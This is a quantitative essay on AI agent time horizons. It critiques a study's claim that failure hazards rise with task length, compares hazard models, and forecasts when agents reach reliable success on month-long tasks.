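In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three runs per task in each of two harnesses. The study included 23,392 runs. They grouped the tasks into four bands by estimated human time and concluded that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer, which would mean a rising hazard.

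Khanal and colleagues' main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. They assume that long tasks contain about four times as many steps as short ones, so a constant hazard per step predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, on long tasks, but the model achieved 22.2%.

The same results support the opposite conclusion when task length is measured in human time. Short tasks take a person at most 5 minutes and long ones at least 30, so every long task is at least six times as long as any short one. With a constant hazard, the success rate on long tasks would therefore be at most 0.758^6, or 19%. The table extends this calculation to all four bands.

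| Human time | Mean success, ten models | Success, Qwen3 30B | Most that a constant hazard allows for Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 min | 76.3% | 75.8% | (starting point) |
| 5 to 30 min | 59.8% | 47.5% | 75.8% |
| 30 to 120 min | 50.5% | 22.2% | 19.0% |
| 120 min or more | 52.1% | 34.3% | 0.1% |

These limits are generous. If a typical short task takes 3 minutes and a typical long one takes an hour, the predicted success rate on long tasks is 0.4%. All ten models exceed the limit for long tasks, although Qwen3 30B does so by less than its margin of error. When task length is measured in human time, success therefore falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, as is also the case on METR's tasks.

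For Qwen3 30B, the hazard per step seems to rise with task length if long tasks have fewer than 5.4 times as many steps as short ones, and to fall if they have more. At the assumed ratio of four, Qwen3 30B does worse on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts, but eight of the ten models do better, so even that ratio doesn't support a general conclusion.

The ratio of tool calls to human time also varies with the type of task. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, the models' average on software tasks dropped from 0.90 in the shortest group of tasks to 0.44 in the longest. On document tasks it hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. The success rates they report combine these two patterns with a third for web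 research.

Six of the ten models did better on very long tasks than on long ones. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, but Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 37.4% of long tasks and 54.5% of very long ones. If longer tasks were just shorter tasks with more steps added, success could never rise with length, whatever the hazard. The very long tasks must therefore differ in some other way that makes them easier for this model.

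Khanal and colleagues attribute the decline they see to positive correlation between errors, since an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. But if a single error makes a run fail, correlation slows the decline. Suppose an agent makes an average of one error per 100 steps. If the errors are independent, 37% of 100-step runs contain none. If they come in bunches of ten, a bunch starts about once in 1,000 steps, and 90% of the runs contain no errors. Persistent errors speed up the decline only if agents can still succeed after one error but not after several.

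As further support, they report that agents on longer tasks more often failed before completing even the first subtask. The share of runs that failed this way rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. But each task has three to six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask of a very long task is usually much longer than that of a short one, and a constant hazard would also produce more failures during it. The runs also had limits on steps and tokens, which agents are more likely to reach on long tasks even if they make no more errors.

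Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect when an agent breaks down. Their detector records a "meltdown" when the variety of the agent's tool calls rises above a threshold. It recorded the most meltdowns for the best models, in up to 19% of runs on very long tasks. To cross the threshold, an agent has to use at least four different tools in about five calls. An agent can do that during normal work by listing a folder, reading a file, editing it and running the tests, so these figures are poor evidence about when agents fail.

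## What each model implies for longer tasks and for forecasts

A forecast of when agents will manage month-long tasks relies on two curves. The success curve shows how one agent's success rate drops as tasks get longer. The horizon trend shows how T50 grows from one generation of agents to the next. A falling hazard along the success curve does not imply that the horizon trend bends upwards.

### Why a falling hazard doesn't bend the trend

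Suppose every agent's success follows a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, the value Ord says the fits cluster around, and better agents differ only in having a larger scale s. T80 is then always 15% of T50, and T99 is always 1/1,160 of it, so when T50 doubles, T80 and T99 double too. With a lower fixed κ, T99 would be a smaller fraction of T50, but both would still grow at the same rate. T50, T80 and T99 also grow at the same rate under the exponential and under a log-logistic curve with a fixed β.

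METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to T50's, because T50 and T80 have grown at almost the same rate. Any success curve that keeps its shape would make T50 and T80 grow at the same rate, whether the hazard is constant or falling. If the shape changed above 80%, where METR can measure little, T99 could grow at a different rate.

The trend bends upwards only if each generation multiplies T50 by a larger factor than the previous one did. This could happen if developers improve their models faster, for example with the help of AI, or if equal improvements start to lengthen horizons by more. The second possibility depends on how the hazard behaves.

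### How much a lower hazard lengthens the horizons

On a Weibull curve, the hazard accumulated up to length t is (t/s)^κ. If an agent's hazard is halved at every point, it gets 2^(1/κ) times as far before accumulating the same total. The horizon at every success rate therefore grows by a factor of 2 if κ is 1, 3.2 if κ is 0.6, and 6.5 if κ is 0.37, the value for people.

When κ is lower, the same proportional cut in the hazard lengthens T50 more, but the trend in T50 is still exponential if κ stays the same and every generation cuts the hazard by the same factor. If T50 doubles every 4 months, the hazard at any given point in a task must halve every 4 months with a κ of 1, every 6.7 months with a κ of 0.6, and every 10.8 months with a κ of 0.37.

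These factors apply only if κ describes what happens within a task. If κ is 0.6 only because the tasks vary in difficulty, and the hazard is constant within each task, then halving every hazard only doubles the horizons. In Zhao's model, halving the hazard multiplies the horizons by 2^(1/k), where k is the within-task shape parameter. Zhao's median estimate of 1/k for frontier models on TH1.1 is 0.52, which gives a factor of only 1.4. Doubling these models' horizons would require cutting the hazard by a factor of almost four.

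If κ fell from one generation to the next while T50 stayed the same, agents would succeed more often on tasks longer than T50 and less often on shorter ones. For example, an agent with a T50 of 16 hours and a κ of 0.6 has a T80 of 2 hours 25 minutes and succeeds 20% of the time on 65-hour tasks. With a κ of 0.37, its T80 would drop to 45 minutes, but it would succeed 20% of the time on 156-hour tasks.

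A fall in κ would also bend the T50 trend if success on short tasks stayed the same, for example if successive agents all succeeded on 90% of one-hour tasks while κ fell in equal steps.

| κ | Success on one-hour tasks | T50 | Growth from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 6.6 hours | |
| 0.8 | 90% | 10.5 hours | 1.6 times |
| 0.6 | 90% | 23 hours | 2.2 times |
| 0.4 | 90% | 111 hours | 4.8 times |

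These agents perform equally well on short tasks, but each agent's failure hazard falls faster during a task than the previous agent's. T50, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, grows faster than exponentially across successive agents.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

AI Futures, a forecasting group, includes faster-than-exponential growth as an option in its forecasts. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* discusses whether to put substantial weight, such as more than 5%, on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements. One AI Futures forecaster mostly agreed with Hilton about how little the past data show, and said the group includes the option mainly for conceptual reasons. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model did, largely because the group now expects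 AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

The conceptual argument is that an agent eventually has most of the skills that long tasks require. An agent that can reliably finish a ten-year project already knows how to plan, keep records and correct its course. Going from ten years to 160 takes four more doublings, and it seems odd for these to require as much progress as the four doublings from one hour to 16. The other part of the argument is that if AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, their horizon must become infinite at some date, whereas an exponential trend is finite at every date.

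Error recovery is a possible mechanism. Suppose an agent makes one serious error for every ten hours of human time, and any that it fails to repair ruins the task. Its T50 is 35 hours if it repairs 80% of these errors, 46 hours at 85%, 69 hours at 90% and 139 hours at 95%. Each gain of five percentage points multiplies T50 by a larger factor (1.3, then 1.5, then 2), and at 100% T50 has no limit.

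An agent may not need to repair every error promptly, as long as every error is reversible. In Miranda's model of a system that goes off track and returns, the chance of being on track levels off above zero as the task gets longer. If it levels off above one half, T50 is infinite even though the system keeps making mistakes.

### Replies to the recovery argument

The repair example assumes that the repair rate rises by the same number of percentage points in each generation. If each generation instead halves the share of errors that go unrepaired, the repair rate rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, and T50 doubles each time, so the trend is exponential. Later gains may be harder, since the remaining errors are probably the ones agents find hardest to notice, such as false assumptions that produce no error message.

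Growth in the half-life could even be slower than exponential. In the three-state model of Wang and colleagues, where a run is clean, contaminated or failed, each increase of 0.1 in the recovery rate adds about 47 steps to the long-run half-life at their illustrative values for new errors and fatal failures. Better recovery alone therefore raises the half-life almost linearly, to at most about 475 steps. To exceed that limit, the agent must also make fewer errors or a smaller share of its errors must be fatal.

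Ord points out that κ has hardly changed as models improved, so the version of the argument in which κ falls has little support so far. The stable κ shows that agents have not been getting relatively better at the late parts of tasks, but they may still have become better at recovering from errors. An agent that repairs more of its errors at every stage of a task has a lower hazard throughout and a curve of the same shape.

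Whether the horizon must become infinite depends on its definition. People's T50 on METR's original suite was about an hour and a half, so an agent could outperform them at every length and still have a finite T50. On any Weibull or log-logistic curve, success eventually drops below 50%. T50 is infinite only if the agent finishes more than half of even the longest tasks, as in Miranda's model.

The claim is more convincing for a horizon defined as the length at which agents and people succeed equally often. In the earlier example, the curve of an agent with a T50 of 3 hours crossed the human curve at 9.5 hours. Doubling the agent's T50 to 6 hours moves the crossing to 60 hours, because the human curve is flatter. This horizon grows much faster than T50, but its growth is still exponential as long as neither slope changes. It becomes infinite only if the agent's slope falls to the human slope.

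### What the measured trend can show

In March 2025 METR compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbolic trend, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential trend fit the horizons of models released since 2019 much better than either alternative. METR also sees no slowdown that would justify fitting an S-shaped curve.

Moss repeated the exercise in February 2026 with the TH1.1 data and an item-response model, in which a linear rise in ability over time corresponds to exponential growth in T50. Moss compared this linear trend with a quadratic curve (faster than exponential), a power law (faster or slower) and a curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well, differing by at most about 6 points on a score that estimates how well each predicts results left out of the fit.

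The forecasts differ considerably. The table gives Moss's mean dates, with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss uses 125 years as the horizon at which AI Futures might expect coding to be automated. The curve that levels off rarely reaches a horizon of even one month.

| Trend | T50 reaches one month | T50 reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
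| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |

Moss's month seems to be a calendar month of about 720 hours. Counting back from September 2028 at Moss's doubling time gives a T50 of about five hours in February 2026, close to METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5. With a month of 167 working hours, the same calculation would give about one hour. The exponential trend would therefore reach 167 hours around the end of 2027, about nine months earlier than the table shows.

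The choice of trend matters much more for distant dates. The mean dates for a T50 of one month are 10 months apart, and those for 125 years are 31 months apart. To see why, suppose T50 is 16 hours now and the next doubling takes four months. T50 reaches 167 hours, or one working month, in 13.5 months if every doubling takes that long, and in 12 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before. But 125 working years are almost 14 doublings away, which takes 56 months at the steady rate and 31 at the accelerating one. At the accelerating rate, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months.

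Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data hardly changed the initial assumption about that date, so they contain almost no information about whether such a date exists. The power-law fit gave some evidence against growth slower than exponential.

A METR researcher replied that the faster-growing curves probably wouldn't fit the data from 2019 onwards well, and expected an exponential or a slightly faster power law to fit best. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fit about equally well overall, but all of them fit poorly around a visible kink in the trend near the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The growth rate may have jumped once and then stayed steady rather than accelerating continuously.

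### How fast the horizons are doubling

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months from models released between 2019 and early 2025. On the TH1.1 data, Moss's exponential trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which is similar to METR's estimate.

Moss warns that these intervals are too narrow because they treat human times as exact. Random errors in those times would add uncertainty, but an error that grows with task length would distort the estimated growth rate. Suppose that whenever the true length of a task quadruples, its recorded length only triples. A doubling time of 4.3 months based on recorded lengths would then be 3.4 months based on true lengths. If the recorded lengths of long tasks were too long instead, the true doubling time would be longer than 4.3 months. METR had timed people on few of its longest tasks, so it is hard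 to rule out either error.

Human time is also an uneven measure of progress, because difficulty plateaus between about 2 and 30 minutes. A generation of agents that crosses this plateau gains almost four doublings of T50, so its progress will seem unusually fast.

The suite's tasks are too short for the newest models. METR issued its warning about values above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. TH1.1 therefore can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed beyond 16 hours.

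Growth in horizons could also slow if the hazard depends on training data. Suppose the hazard falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, the data grow tenfold each year, and horizons grow eightfold each year, doubling every four months. If developers could then only quadruple the data each year, the doubling time would lengthen to about 6.6 months under the same power law. This assumes that data are the main cause of progress, which nobody has shown. Changing κ would alter the strength of the link between hazard and horizon but not the slowdown.

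### A month-long task

For an agent with a T50 of 16 hours, a task that takes a person 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, is 10.4 times as long as T50. With a constant hazard, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5^10.4, or 0.07%. The probability is 6% on a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and 13% on a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8. The table shows how these probabilities change if T50 doubles every four months.

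| T50 | Months from now | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0 | 0.07% | 6% | 13% |
| 32 hours | 4 | 3% | 15% | 21% |
| 64 hours | 8 | 16% | 29% | 32% |
| 128 hours | 12 | 40% | 44% | 45% |
| 256 hours | 16 | 64% | 58% | 58% |

All three curves reach 50% at the same time, when T50 reaches 167 hours. That is 3.4 doublings away, which takes a little over a year at four months per doubling and about two years at seven. Until then, the curves differ. With a constant hazard, agents almost never complete month-long tasks now but often do within a year. With a falling hazard, they already complete them occasionally, and their success rate rises more slowly.

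This difference matters to anyone who can make many attempts at a task. If every month-long task had a 6% chance of success, an agent would need 17 attempts on average, compared with almost 1,400 under a constant hazard. But the 6% may come mostly from easy tasks that agents nearly always pass, in which case retrying a hard task would help little. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

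The wait for high reliability is much longer, and it depends on the curve. T99 reaches any given length 6.1 doublings after T50 does with a constant hazard, 10.2 doublings after with the Weibull curve and 8.3 with the log-logistic. The next table converts these lags into years and compares them with the ones Ord gave in 2025, which assumed a constant hazard and a seven-month doubling time. (Ord rounded them to 1, 2, 4 and 6 years.)

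| Success rate | Constant hazard, 7 months | Constant hazard, 4 months | Weibull, κ = 0.6, 4 months | Log-logistic, β = 0.8, 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 3.6 years | 2.0 years | 3.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 99.9% | 5.5 years | 3.1 years | 5.2 years | 4.2 years |

The lags in the Weibull column are almost the same as Ord's original estimates because the changes to his two assumptions nearly cancel out. A κ of 0.6 multiplies every lag by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and shortening the doubling time from seven months to four divides it by 1.75.

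For the agent with a T50 of 16 hours, 99% success on month-long tasks is 3.2 years away under a constant hazard, 4.5 years under the Weibull curve and 3.9 years under the log-logistic. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape up to 99% success, which no data can confirm, and that T50 keeps doubling at the same rate, up to 14 more times.

Moss's forecasts for 80% success show how much the treatment of differences between tasks can matter. On the exponential trend, the typical T80, for tasks of average difficulty, reaches a one-month horizon five months after T50 does. The marginal T80, for tasks drawn at random, reaches it 25 months after T50, a lag of almost six doublings. All three curves put T80 at most three doublings behind T50. METR researchers dispute the marginal figures.

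The dates also apply only to tasks like METR's. In other domains, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. If an agent's T50 in some field is a sixteenth of its T50 on software tasks, that field is four doublings behind. At four months per doubling, the date when agents reach 50% success on month-long tasks moves from about one year away to about two and a half years away.

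### Splitting a long task between agents

The shape of the hazard also determines whether a long task should go to one agent or to several in turn. If n fresh agents each do an equal part, the accumulated hazard is multiplied by n^(1−k), where k is the within-task shape. With ten agents, it stays the same if k is 1. It grows by a factor of 2.5 if k is 0.6, because each new agent starts again at the high early hazard. If k is 2, it shrinks by a factor of ten, because no agent works long enough to reach the higher hazard later in the task.

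Suppose ten agents with a T50 of 16 hours split the month-long task. Each part takes 16.7 hours, so each agent has a little less than a 50% chance of success, and all ten succeed less than 0.1% of the time. This is nearly the same for every k because each part is about as long as T50, but a single agent's chance of completing the whole task depends heavily on k. If k is 1, a single agent would succeed 0.07% of the time, so splitting the task makes no difference. If k is 0.6, it would succeed 6% of the time, and splitting the task eliminates most of that chance. If k is 2, it would practically never succeed.

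A κ of 0.6 is a reason to avoid splitting tasks only if it reflects a hazard that declines as each task proceeds. Zhao's repeated-run estimates suggest that splitting may help, though they have caveats. Whatever the shape of the hazard, the calculation leaves out the effort of explaining the work to each new agent and joining the parts together.

Checking the parts matters more than any of this. Suppose someone can reliably tell whether each part is correct and can have an agent repeat it until it is. Each part then takes about two attempts, so the whole project takes about 340 hours of work, measured in human time. Repeating the undivided task until it succeeds would take about 2,800 hours with a k of 0.6, and about 230,000 with a constant hazard. Splitting takes much less work even when the hazard falls, because after a failure the agent repeats only one part instead of the whole month-long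 task. This requires that someone can check the parts separately and that a new attempt can fix a failure. A wrong decision in the overall plan meets neither condition, since every part can pass its own check while the project fails.
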